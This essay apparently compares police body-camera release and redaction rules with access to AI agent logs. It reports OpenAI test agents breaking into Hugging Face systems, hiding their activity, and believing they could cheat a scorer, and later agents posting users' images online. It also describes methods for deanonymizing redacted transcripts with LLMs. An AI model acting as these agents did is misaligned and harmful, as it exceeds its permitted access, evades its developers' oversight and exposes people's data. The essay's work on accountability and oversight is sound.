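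Wider access for assessors brings security risks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of its credits for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. These assessors work on the company's own premises and equipment, which avoids creating another copy of the logs that could be stolen.

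### When a company has no choice

A state attorney general can investigate without the invitation that every inquiry described so far depended on. California law allows its attorney general to subpoena records during an investigation, before filing any lawsuit, and to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The attorney general has now served a subpoena on OpenAI. A company can dispute what a subpoena covers, but it can't choose the dates and questions as OpenAI did with METR. But government lawyers may struggle with transcripts that experts needed $400,000 of computing to analyse, and the public may learn little unless the investigation leads to a case.

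In the European Union, Article 21 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to give national authorities access to the logs those systems generate automatically. An authority must give reasons for its request and keep what it receives confidential. But Article 21, like the Act's retention rules, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It also covers only logs under the provider's control. If an agent that screens job applicants keeps part of its log with the employer that uses it, the authority may have to approach the employer separately.

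The Act gives the European Commission broader powers over companies that make general-purpose models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Under Articles 91 and 92, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The experts can ask for access to the model, including its source code. They could have METR's skills and would not need a company's invitation. However, the two articles focus on documents and models and do not mention logs of an agent's past work.

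The proposed US SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. But it would address Gyges's main objection, because a company could not revoke the evaluators' access. For serious incidents, the sensible arrangement is probably a public authority that can demand the record and pays experts like METR's to read it, so that they don't have to worry about whether the company will invite them back.

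None of this is necessary for an ordinary mistake like the clinic's misdirected email. A health privacy regulator could ask the clinic and the software company for the log of that one run.

### Twenty million conversations

Courts can force companies to hand over far more. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train AI models, and other publishers and authors have brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT logs to find out how often the chatbot reproduced their work. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this overrode its promises to users. The duty to save new chats ended that September.

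The order blocked the deletion of conversations from many millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. It was roughly like responding to complaints about police searches by barring a city from deleting any body-camera video. The justification for the hold was that nobody yet knew which chats mattered. But a random sample, set aside early, would have preserved much of the same evidence with less intrusion on users' privacy.

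In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, and it wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant ones. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users had privacy interests, but found that limiting the order to a sample, removing identifying details and restricting who could see the chats adequately protected those interests. He also distinguished the users, who had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, from people whose phones the government secretly taps.

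If OpenAI's figure was right, only about 2,000 of the 20 million conversations were relevant. The rest can still matter, because a lawyer needs them to show how often copying happens. Two thousand copied articles would be one per 10,000 conversations in the full set, but one per 10 in a set of 20,000. Letting OpenAI decide what is relevant is also a problem because, as the defendant, it has an interest in leaving out damaging conversations.

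This reasoning should not apply to every lawsuit about an agent. If Dana Marsh sued over one misdirected email, her lawyers would need the log of one run and perhaps the agent's instructions. They would need a sample of other patients' runs only if they claimed that the agent often confused people with similar names. Even then, a neutral expert could count the errors and give both sides the total without showing them the patients' appointments.

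### Traces outside the company

Outsiders can sometimes investigate without access to the company's logs. The websites and services that agents visit can provide evidence, as the building's camera did in Marion County. Transluce and the security company Asymmetric Security have reconstructed some of what agents did from traces they left publicly online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had shared files on an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face itself, so OpenAI was not the only company with evidence of what they had done.

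Hugging Face also investigated the attack from its own side and, according to The Decoder, counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. It didn't need OpenAI's permission, and anyone who later received OpenAI's logs could compare the two accounts.

These traces have the same limits as a bystander's video. Hugging Face could see what an attacker did to its systems, but not who the attacker was. Its records also couldn't show that many of the agents mistakenly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. The evidence of that belief was in their chains of thought, which only OpenAI had. OpenAI had never turned on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

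## When must a record be made public, and who decides?

Investigators can review a record in confidence, but residents can judge a police shooting for themselves only if the record is public. American jurisdictions use four main kinds of rule for releasing body-camera footage. The rules differ most in whether they set a deadline and who can postpone it.

| Kind of rule | Trigger | Clock | Main exceptions | Who decides |
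|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline after a critical incident: Chicago | Certain shootings; a Taser or force in custody that causes death or great bodily harm | 60 days from the incident | One extension of up to 30 days | A civilian watchdog publishes |
| Deadline after a critical incident: California | A shot fired by an officer, or force that causes death or great bodily injury | 45 days from when the agency knew or should have known | Longer delay for an investigation; privacy | The police agency, which must justify any delay |
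| Deadline after a complaint and a request: Colorado | An allegation of misconduct, then a request for the video | 21 days from the request | Up to 45 days from the allegation for an investigation; blurring for privacy | The police agency; the prosecutor must explain a delay |
| Discretion or court order: Alabama, North Carolina | The agency's own choice, or a petition to a judge | No fixed date for publication | Whatever the agency or judge accepts | The agency or a judge |
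| Ordinary public-records law: Alaska, Delaware | A request from anyone | The same as for other public records | Investigations, privacy, safety | The agency first, then usually a court |

### Deadlines after a critical incident

Chicago used to wait for investigations to end before it released video of police shootings. A task force blamed this practice for "inconsistencies, confusion and public mistrust", according to The Daily Line, a news site, and in June 2016 the city adopted a 60-day deadline. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of Compliance with the City of Chicago's Video Release Policy* (2020) sets out which shootings and injuries trigger it. The city counts the days from the incident, so arguing about when officials learned of it does not extend the deadline. Khwaja's *Release of Video* explains that the police or the watchdog may ask in writing for one extension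 of up to 30 days.

The watchdog that publishes the material, the Civilian Office of Police Accountability (COPA), releases much more than body-camera video. COPA (2025) lists 911 calls, radio traffic, arrest reports, officers' reports on their use of force, and video from other people's cameras. Residents can compare what officers wrote with what the cameras recorded, including cameras that no officer controlled. The inspector general found that the city had failed to post material as required for 33 of 122 incidents.

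California's looser law requires someone to request the recording and lets police withhold it for 45 days if releasing it would interfere with an investigation, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Police video (e.g, body camera footage, dashcam videos)*, a guide to state laws. The California Government Code allows further delay, up to a year, if the agency demonstrates that release would substantially interfere with the investigation. To keep withholding the recording after a year, the agency needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. An agency that delays must give the requester its specific reasons in writing and an estimated release date.

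A video that Chicago must publish within 90 days could stay private in a California city for more than a year. California police can also withhold a video if the privacy of someone in it outweighs the public interest, although that person can still request it. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a city may not charge requesters for the time its staff spend redacting footage.

In the District of Columbia, the mayor, rather than the police chief, must publish the recordings and the names of the officers directly involved within five days of a death or a serious use of force. The mayor must also keep a public database of earlier deaths. The police union argued that these requirements violated officers' right to privacy, but the District's highest court ruled against the union in 2023.

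Unusually, the District lets the injured person, or the next of kin of someone who died, stop the release by telling the mayor that they don't consent. Officials could press a grieving family to object, but the rule limits this risk somewhat because the District still releases the video if officials can't reach the family or the family says nothing.

### When a complaint starts the clock

A Colorado police department may have to release footage even if nobody was badly hurt. A complaint of misconduct from a civilian, another officer or a nonprofit organisation can trigger this duty. Once someone requests the video, the department has 21 days to release all its recordings of the incident.

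Suppose a woman complains on 1 March that an officer shoved her during a traffic stop, and a journalist requests the video on 10 March. The department has until 31 March to release it. If the prosecutor believes release would jeopardise an active investigation, the department can usually wait until 15 April, 45 days after the complaint. The prosecutor must write down the reason at the time, and the public receives that explanation with the video. Chicago's deadline would not apply to this incident.

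Colorado also requires the police to tell people when they withhold a video to protect those people's privacy. The police must blur sensitive scenes, such as a mental health crisis. If blurring isn't enough, they can withhold the video from the public, but within 20 days of the complaint they must tell the person concerned about the right to waive the protection and have the video published.

Connecticut is faster in some cases. When someone requests footage of an officer's alleged use of force, the officer may watch it first, but the police must disclose it within 96 hours of the request. Footage that shows a minor or a victim of domestic or sexual abuse is mostly exempt.

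A complaint is a good trigger for release when the person affected was there and saw the officer. It would work less well for AI agents, because people like Dana Marsh may never learn that they have anything to complain about.

### Where no deadline applies

Alabama leaves release largely to the police. Its supreme court held in 2021 that the police could treat body-camera video as an investigative record and withhold it. A 2023 law lets people who appear in a video ask to watch it, but the police may refuse without giving a reason. In North Carolina, a judge decides whether to make video public and can overrule the police, but the law sets no deadline for release.

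Other states, including Alaska, have no special rule for body-camera footage and apply their general public-records law. Alaska's police may withhold footage if release could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement proceedings, prevent a fair trial or invade a witness's privacy. These concerns are reasonable, but every police shooting leads to an investigation, so the exemption is most useful to the police in the cases the public most wants to see.

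The scope of an investigation exemption depends on who interprets it. Delaware's attorney general concluded in 2022 that it could apply to body-camera video as soon as the police receive "initial notice of a potential issue". That would cover much of the footage people are likely to request. By contrast, Hawaii's Office of Information Practices warned agencies in 2021 not to withhold such recordings wholesale and told them to decide case by case.

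Illinois ties its release rule to its retention rule. Routine footage is generally closed to public-records requests, while footage flagged because of a serious event, such as a shooting, is generally open. The same arrangement makes sense for agent logs, because the facts that justify keeping a record longer often also give the public an interest in it.

### ICE and its "best interests"

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) adopted its body-camera policy in February 2025 but was slow to buy cameras. In July 2026 its officers shot and killed a homebuilder in Houston and, days later, a 25-year-old motorist in Maine. No body camera recorded either shooting. ICE spent $30.9 million on camera equipment that month, starting the day after the Maine shooting.

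MPR News' *ICE will release body camera video...*, an Associated Press story, describes how ICE will decide what to publish. After a shooting or another encounter in which agents cause death or serious injury, a committee that includes top ICE officials and lawyers reviews the footage. It recommends whether to release the footage promptly, based on whether release would be "in the best interests of the agency". If so, ICE aims to publish within 72 hours, which would be faster than even the District of Columbia.

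But the 72 hours apply only to footage that ICE has already decided to release. The director, or someone the director designates, can withhold a video or delay its release indefinitely because of "specific and compelling circumstances" that redaction or other means can't resolve. The policy doesn't define those circumstances, and ICE did not answer when the Associated Press asked how it would decide.

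Christopher Schneider, a professor at Brandon University in Canada who studies body cameras, told the Associated Press that some police agencies routinely release footage selectively but seldom admit it in a written policy. Schneider expects ICE to publish recordings that make its officers look brave and immigrants look like dangerous criminals. ICE's policy requires it to hide every officer's face, name and badge number in the videos it publishes, so viewers could not tell whether the same officer appeared in two videos.

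ICE's acting director, David Venturella, objected to the story. According to the Associated Press, he argued that the policy merely clarifies that ICE should not release footage that could compromise investigations or privacy, and that it mirrors other federal agencies' policies. He also accused the news agency of confusing the expedited release of footage after a death or serious injury with ICE's broader authority to release footage.

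Venturella's distinction is real. If ICE decides not to publish a video within days, a journalist can still request it under the federal Freedom of Information Act and challenge a refusal in court. But that can take years, and expedited release matters most after a fatal shooting because people form their opinions in the first few days. Investigations and privacy are also much narrower grounds than the agency's "best interests". If ICE intends to withhold footage only on those two grounds, it could replace the phrase in the policy with them.

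Without a deadline, an agency can withhold footage for months, as ICE's sister agency, Customs and Border Protection, has done. Its agents' cameras recorded the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026. In February its commissioner, Rodney Scott, told lawmakers that the video was part of an investigation and that the public would see it "when it's appropriate". He gave no date, so nobody can prove that the agency is late, though it had still not released the video in August. Chicago's rule would have required release by late March, or by late April with the one extension it allows.

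### Fifteen days in Madison

In July 2026 a police officer in Madison, Wisconsin, shot and killed Corey Ruiz, a homeless man. According to the police, Ruiz had pulled a knife during a struggle with four officers and injured the one who fired. Bystanders' videos circulated widely, but there was no body-camera footage. Madison, unlike nearly every other city of its size, didn't require its officers to wear cameras (WTMJ, 2026).

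The city plans to equip more officers with cameras by summer 2027, and a workgroup of council members is writing a release policy before most of the cameras arrive. Its draft of 16 November would have the police release video of shootings, deaths and other critical incidents within 15 days, with limited exceptions. The Madison Focal's *Madison Weighs 15-Day Deadline for Releasing Police Video of Critical Incidents* reports that the rule would cover bystander and private surveillance video in the police's possession. The police would also make reasonable efforts to let a dead person's family view the footage within 48 hours. The police chief, John Patterson, has publicly agreed that a department with cameras can't just "sit on the footage".

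Madison copied both deadlines from Milwaukee, where a civilian commission adopted them unanimously in April 2023. The police union sued to block them, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Police Must Release Crime Footage Within 15 Days* (2023). The Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service explains that Milwaukee's police chief can also apply the 15-day rule to any other incident the chief considers critical. This discretion can therefore increase what the public sees, unlike the ICE director's, which can only reduce it.

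The Madison Focal's *Madison Body Camera Debate* (2026) reports that neither the Dane County district attorney, who prosecutes police shootings, nor the state's Division of Criminal Investigation, which investigates them, has signed off on a 15-day deadline for releasing footage, and that the workgroup has also discussed 60 and 90 days. The Madison Focal's *Madison Weighs 15-Day Deadline for Releasing Body Camera Video* (2026) reports that critics, including some law enforcement officials, fear early release could compromise investigations or interfere with the rights of the people involved.

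Wisconsin's attorney general gave much the same reason in 2016 for withholding video of a fatal Milwaukee shooting that had set off riots. Police Magazine (2016) reported that the footage would stay private until the district attorney decided whether to bring charges.

State investigators and the district attorney can probably block the 15-day rule. In a memo about one death involving an officer, Madison's city attorney concluded that the police could not share their records without approval from both. The workgroup therefore plans only to recommend a model policy and ask Patterson to negotiate with these officials. Milwaukee's talks with its own prosecutors and investigators took several years. Madison's workgroup is due to report by 30 March 2027.

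Investigators need time to question witnesses before footage is released, because watching a video can change what witnesses remember. But 15 days is usually enough to interview the main witnesses. In Ruiz's case, the witnesses could already watch the bystanders' videos, so withholding police footage would have done little to protect their memories. The 2016 approach of waiting for a charging decision is worse than a 60-day limit, because a slow prosecutor can delay release indefinitely. A better compromise would be to keep the 15-day limit and let the district attorney request a short extension in writing, with reasons that the public can read.

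### How the attack on Hugging Face became public

No comparable deadline applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The agents were taking part in internal tests, so no customer had a log of what they did. The public depended on what the two companies chose to publish and what OpenAI allowed outside investigators to publish.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | What the public still lacked |
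|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent | Whose agent it was |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its models were responsible and gives a short overview | What data they reached, and for how long |
| 28–29 July | OpenAI adds brief updates; Hugging Face publishes a 23-page report | A full account from OpenAI |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff give a talk at Black Hat, a security conference | A written report |
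| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report; outside investigators publish 91 pages | The full transcripts and the agents' instructions |

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack publicly, three days after its final peak. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it told users that some internal datasets and credentials had been exposed, recommended that they replace their access tokens, and said it had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face didn't know which AI model was behind the agents. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

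OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly a day later. OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and its findings preliminary, and promised to share more when its investigation was complete. It deserves credit for admitting this so quickly, because Hugging Face had not identified the model and might have taken much longer to do so.

However, the first account left large gaps. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI did not disclose what data the agents had accessed or how long they had been inside before anyone noticed. The two companies also gave materially different descriptions of how the agents got in. Without the logs, readers could not tell whether one company was mistaken or each was describing a different part of the same attack.

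Researchers soon asked for the record. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, called for a detailed transcript to learn whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking or whether its subagents had drifted from its goals. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a policy centre at Georgetown University, asked for "far more details" so that others could learn from the incident. According to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way, a reason a police chief might also give after a shooting.

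On 29 July, Hugging Face published its full report. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had contributed to it and posted a seven-point update of its own. The following week, OpenAI staff told the Black Hat audience that the activity had begun in May and showed some of the messages the agents had left for one another.

OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, 37 days after linking its agents to the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes it as almost all text, with a timeline in a table at the end. In the report, OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. The report did not include the instructions that researchers had given the agents, or even the messages that OpenAI staff had already shown at Black Hat. Instead, it gave a hypothetical example of a message that one agent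 might have sent another. Hugging Face's report was a few pages shorter but contained lines of code and other evidence from its own systems.

Thirty-seven days compares well with the 45 days allowed in California and the 60 allowed in Chicago, but agencies there have to release the recording itself. OpenAI acted more like a police department that publishes a written account of a shooting and withholds the video. The outside investigators could quote only the passages that OpenAI approved.

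An honest account of an incident can still mislead readers. OpenAI's post of 21 July gave a motive for the attack that the outside investigators rejected after reading the transcripts. If OpenAI had released Schulman's transcript in July, other researchers might have found the error a month earlier.

OpenAI also had good reasons not to publish everything at once. Raw transcripts would have included usable credentials and instructions for exploiting software that other organisations had not yet fixed. Most of these reasons expire, usually within weeks, as companies repair the flaws and cancel the credentials. California's approach of allowing an initial delay, then requiring stronger evidence for each further one, suits this well. Trade secrets may need protection for longer, but a company can remove a description of its training methods without withholding the whole transcript. Since the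 agents were in internal tests, their logs were also less likely than a commercial agent's to contain many private customer conversations.

### Incident reports that go to officials

Lawmakers have started to require reports about serious AI incidents, but the reports go to governments, and the public sees little of them.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
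| California's SB 53 | The state Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An annual summary of anonymised, combined information, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Annual reports by the office |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The national authority that supervises the market | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No routine publication of individual reports |

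California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most advanced AI models since January 2026. An incident report under the law must give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short plain-language description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law exempts these reports from the state's public-records act, so a journalist can't use that act to obtain them. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

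SB 53 may not cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. The law covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did conceal what they were doing, but they were taking a test of hacking ability, so lawyers could dispute whether the test was designed to provoke the behaviour.

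If the law did apply, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report, 15 days after it found the evidence. State officials would then have had the basic facts roughly three weeks before the public received OpenAI's full account. But residents would have had to wait until 2027 for an annual summary that need not mention OpenAI. Combining reports makes sense when there are hundreds of them, but if there are only two or three in a year, the summary will either identify the companies anyway or be too vague to use.

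Article 73 would have helped even less, because it covers high-risk AI systems on the European market, and an experimental model in a company's test environment has not been put on the market.

Companies may report more candidly if they know officials will keep the details private, and officials can act on a report without publishing it. But the four facts California asks for contain few secrets. The state could publish each report's short description after a fixed delay, such as Chicago's 60 days, unless the company showed that this would endanger someone or expose an unfixed flaw. Residents would then at least know that an incident had happened and which company to ask about it.

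### Requests for officials' chatbot conversations

Public-records laws already apply to some AI logs because they cover what officials write in the course of their work. In 2025 the magazine New Scientist used Britain's Freedom of Information Act to request the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. The government refused to release the full history because it included both personal and official use, but it released the official conversations. In them, Kyle asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

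That summer, reporters at Cascade PBS and the radio station KNKX obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham under Washington State's Public Records Act. City staff had used the chatbot to draft policy documents, replies to residents and a mayor's letter supporting a Native American nation's grant application. Someone who requested only the finished letter would not have learned that staff had used a chatbot to draft it.

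These were conversations with a chatbot, but the same laws should usually cover the log of an agent that does government work. Washington's definition of a public record includes writing that an agency prepares, owns, uses or retains, whatever its physical form. Britain's law also covers information that a company holds on a public authority's behalf, so an authority can't avoid a request by leaving the log on a supplier's servers. Neither law covers OpenAI's logs of its own internal tests or the logs of a private clinic that works only for private patients.

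An agent's log would be harder to release than Kyle's questions about podcasts. If an agent processes applications for housing benefit, its log will contain the applicants' incomes, addresses and family problems, and officials would have to remove these before giving it to a reporter. They could more easily release the agent's general instructions and a count of the applications it refused. The reporter would also have to request the log before the supplier deletes it.

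## Does redaction protect the people in the record?

Before police release a body-camera video, someone usually edits it to hide people whose privacy matters more than their part in the event. Washington State's public-records law lists what may need hiding. Since 2016 it has presumed that disclosure would be highly offensive if the footage shows the inside of a home, a patient in a medical facility, a child, an intimate image or a dead body. It presumes the same of footage that identifies a victim or witness of domestic violence or sexual assault, but not of footage that only shows a bystander on a pavement.

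Editors blur faces, house numbers and computer screens, and mute spoken names and addresses. The camera moves with the officer, so each blur has to follow a face from frame to frame, and if it misses the face in a single frame, a viewer can pause the video there. Even if the blurring is perfect, a neighbour may still recognise the person by their voice, coat or dog.

Redacting footage takes a lot of staff time. The television channel NY1 sued the New York police in 2016 after the department quoted it $36,000 for about 190 hours of body-camera video. At the department's rate of $120 an hour, that was 300 hours of work, or more than an hour and a half for each hour of footage.

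### When someone asks for all of it

In 2014 Tim Clemans, a programmer who was anonymous at first, asked the Seattle police for practically all their video. Washington's law doesn't let an agency refuse a request because it is too large, and the department could not have redacted so much footage by hand. The department was about to pilot body cameras, and the request put the pilot in doubt.

Clemans dropped the request in return for a chance to help. The police invited programmers to a hackathon that December, and early in 2015 they began posting body-camera videos on YouTube, fully blurred and without sound. Viewers could use the blurred copies to find the video they wanted, then request a properly edited version. The copies were a clever index and took very little work to make, because nobody had to decide what to hide, but they were a poor record of police conduct. A viewer could see two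 people struggling but not whether one of them held a knife.

The legislature then made such requests harder. Under the 2016 law, people who request body-camera video must identify a person or officer involved, a case number, or the time and place of the incident. Most must also pay for redaction, but people directly involved in the incident are exempt from that charge.

### Arrests as entertainment

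Some people request footage because it is entertaining. YouTube channels use public-records requests to obtain videos of drunk-driving arrests and roadside arguments, publish them under mocking titles and earn money from ads. The people in the videos are often drunk, frightened or ill, and the videos stay online even if prosecutors later drop the charges.

Redaction does little for these people. An adult arrested on a public road is usually outside the protected categories, and blurring that person's face would also make it harder to check how the police treated them. Hartzog (2018), in *Body Cameras and the Path to Redeem Privacy Law*, blames lawmakers' habit of treating public records as either hidden or released without restrictions. Hartzog wants the law to also value obscurity, the protection people get when information about them is hard to find. A video that a journalist can request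 from a police archive is obscure in this sense, but it has lost that obscurity by the time it has two million views.

Since 2024, state legislatures have responded mainly with fees. A Wisconsin law passed that year lets police charge for redaction but generally exempts requesters who certify that they won't use the footage for financial gain. Ohio's law, in force since 2025, lets police charge up to $75 per hour of video and $750 per request, whatever the requester's purpose. Wisconsin's approach is better at singling out people who profit from footage, though a newspaper editor might hesitate to sign because the paper also sells its work. Ohio's fees could easily deter local reporters more than popular channels, which can earn back $750 from one video. Neither law gives the person in the video a way to object.

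### Why text is harder to clean

Redacting an agent log is much harder than it looks. The log has no faces to track, and a computer can find every "Marsh" in it instantly. But the scheduling agent's log also contains a cardiology visit on Thursday at 10:30, and in a small town, a colleague who knows Dana took Thursday morning off may be able to identify her from that.

Researchers ran into this problem when they considered sharing conversations from a chatbot experiment. According to *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), they could easily replace an address with a placeholder, but fully removing identifying details was very challenging. Their example was a participant who became an assistant professor in 2018 and started a popular online course in 2020. Even without the subject of the course, few people would fit that description.

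Agents add material to the log that the user never typed. Xia and Park (2026), in *SlotGuard*, describe how file paths, email addresses and access keys enter transcripts through the results of tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command. A user who asks an agent to find an invoice may see only the invoice, while the log holds forty messages that the agent opened during the search, from people who don't know the user. Some of these messages may contain a company's prices or another person's password. Whoever redacts the log has to read all of it to learn who is in it, whereas an editor of police video can usually see who is present.

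### What software misses

Nobody can read millions of log entries by hand, so companies use software to find personal data. For privacy, the most important measure of this software is recall, the share of real identifiers it catches. A tool with 99% recall will miss four identifiers, on average, in a transcript that contains 400. If the misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 400 is 0.99^400, or about 2%.

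Real tools do worse. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a model that marks names, contact details, account numbers and secrets such as passwords in text. OpenAI measured its recall at 98.04% on a public test set, which *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) describes as synthetic text. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the tool on 32 test sets and found much lower recall. The table applies some of these rates to the transcript with 400 identifiers.

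| Recall | Where the rate comes from | Identifiers missed, on average | Chance of missing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Assumption | 4 | About 2% |
| 98.04% | OpenAI's own test | 8 | About 1 in 2,700 |
| 84.9% | Uppala, general personal data | 60 | Practically zero |
| 81.8% | Uppala, medical text | 73 | Practically zero |
| 49.0% | Uppala, English financial text | 204 | Practically zero |

Uppala's rates are somewhat too harsh for this purpose because Uppala counted a catch only if the tool marked exactly the right characters. Hiding "Dana Marsh" but not her middle initial would have counted as a miss. But even by OpenAI's own figure, the tool would miss eight identifiers in the transcript. To have a 95% chance of catching every identifier, its miss rate could be no higher than about one in 7,800.

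Misses tend to cluster rather than occur independently. A tool that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably fail each time the name appears, so some transcripts will have many mistakes and others none. The chance of a perfect result is therefore better than the table suggests. But if the software replaces Daniel's name with "Person 2" in 30 places and misses it in the thirty-first, that one miss often lets a reader work out who Person 2 is in the other 30.

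Even if two tools each caught 98.04% and made unrelated mistakes, using both would leave a clean transcript only about 86% of the time. Tools that learned from similar examples are likely to miss the same things, which would lower that rate.

Other tests also found large gaps in automatic redaction. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) compared several detectors on legal and medical text and found that they caught between 31% and 72% of the personal information. On *RedactionBench* (2026), a set of 200 documents, the best systems, leading AI models with tools, averaged 0.71 on the benchmark's own score.

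These figures also depend on what the testers count as an identifier. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled two widely used test sets under one detailed definition. In one set, the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" was originally labelled a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. For five kinds of identifier in that set, 59% to 86% of the examples counted only under the original labels. The other set's original labels left out numerical internet addresses inside web links. These made up nearly all of the 29% of numerical internet addresses that counted only under the new labels.

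The omission matters for agent logs because they are full of web links, and a company could report excellent recall on a test that didn't count them. Hsu and Berlin's own detector, which is small enough to scan large volumes of text with little computing power, had the best recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under their labels and 9 of 14 under the original ones. But it detects only 12 kinds of structured identifier, such as phone numbers and bank accounts, which don't include names or passwords.

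### Finding people from what is left

Even a tool that removed every name would leave context that can identify people. In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 interviews, with identifying details removed, in which professionals told an AI interviewer how they used AI at work. Within weeks, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) showed that a model with web search could identify the people in some of the interviews. The model took a scientist's description of a research project and searched for the published paper. This worked for 6 of 24 interviews that mentioned specific projects.

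*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) identified 9 of 33 scientists in the same interviews. It also matched pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News to real people, with results that would take a dedicated human investigator hours. The time needed to identify each person used to protect people in large archives, but LLMs have mostly removed that protection.

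Scientists are easy to identify because they publish. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched for matches across all 1,250 interviews and could verify 43, or 3.4%. Redaction seems to have protected most participants, but the researchers had no list of the real names, so they could not know how many people their method had missed.

Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews about real people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit under their own names. They removed all personal names and most other direct identifiers, then asked 15 configurations of AI models to identify each person. The models with web access could make up to ten searches per interview, but the researchers hid any search results that came from the Reddit forum itself. The five best configurations each identified between 47% and 48% of the people. Three models that anyone can download identified between 15% and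 28% without searching, using what they had learned in training.

These people had public careers and websites, so the results overstate the risk to someone like Dana Marsh. They are more relevant to an agent that works for a surgeon, a company director or a local politician. The models' confidence ratings were also fairly reliable. For the six strongest configurations with web search, between 18% and 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with between 89% and 97% of the names the models marked as high-confidence. An attacker could therefore keep only the high-confidence names and have a short, reliable list.

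Wen and Li then masked every named person, place and organisation, the usual remedy, in interviews that models had already identified. At least one model still identified 85.3% of the sample. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the models' average accuracy, but some models detected that the false details didn't fit and disregarded them as transcription errors. False details are also a bad idea in evidence, because a reader who doesn't know which ones are false may draw the wrong conclusion about the agent.

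Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested an attacker who already has some of a person's earlier conversations under their real identity. An AI company or a thief who has copied its archive would be in this position. The researchers used real conversations between programmers and coding agents. An earlier filter had removed the personal data it detected, and the researchers also removed file paths, web links, usernames and project names. They gave the attacker the oldest three-quarters of the conversations and asked who had written the newest quarter.

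The attack compared each new conversation with the old ones and picked the closest match in meaning. It correctly identified between 50% and 75% of about 30 programmers in at least one conversation, and wrongly matched no more than 10% of people who weren't in its records. In a much larger group of ordinary chatbot users, it identified at most about 10%. The sample of programmers is small, but the difference makes sense because a programmer may work on the same project for months and have similar conversations about it throughout. People who use an agent for their daily work will often have similarly repetitive conversations.

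### Fifty-three images

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken images users had put into ChatGPT and posted them to image-hosting sites. The company had found 53 instances, according to *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026). The images came from users who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI had most of them taken down and was still trying to remove the rest. This was the first publicly known case of its agents mishandling user data.

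OpenAI had already redacted the user data that its agents leaked. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, reports that the company removes account details before training and then uses a version of Privacy Filter to remove names, contact details and account numbers. But a photograph can identify someone without any of these. OpenAI would not say whether the leaked images showed real people.

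The redaction presumably kept OpenAI from telling the people concerned, because OpenAI said that it could not link the images back to user accounts. The unattributable Notion transcripts raised the same problem. A custodian could keep the link between a record and its owner under separate control, perhaps with an outside organisation that would use it only to notify people. That link could also be stolen, so keeping it makes sense only where a leak could do real harm.

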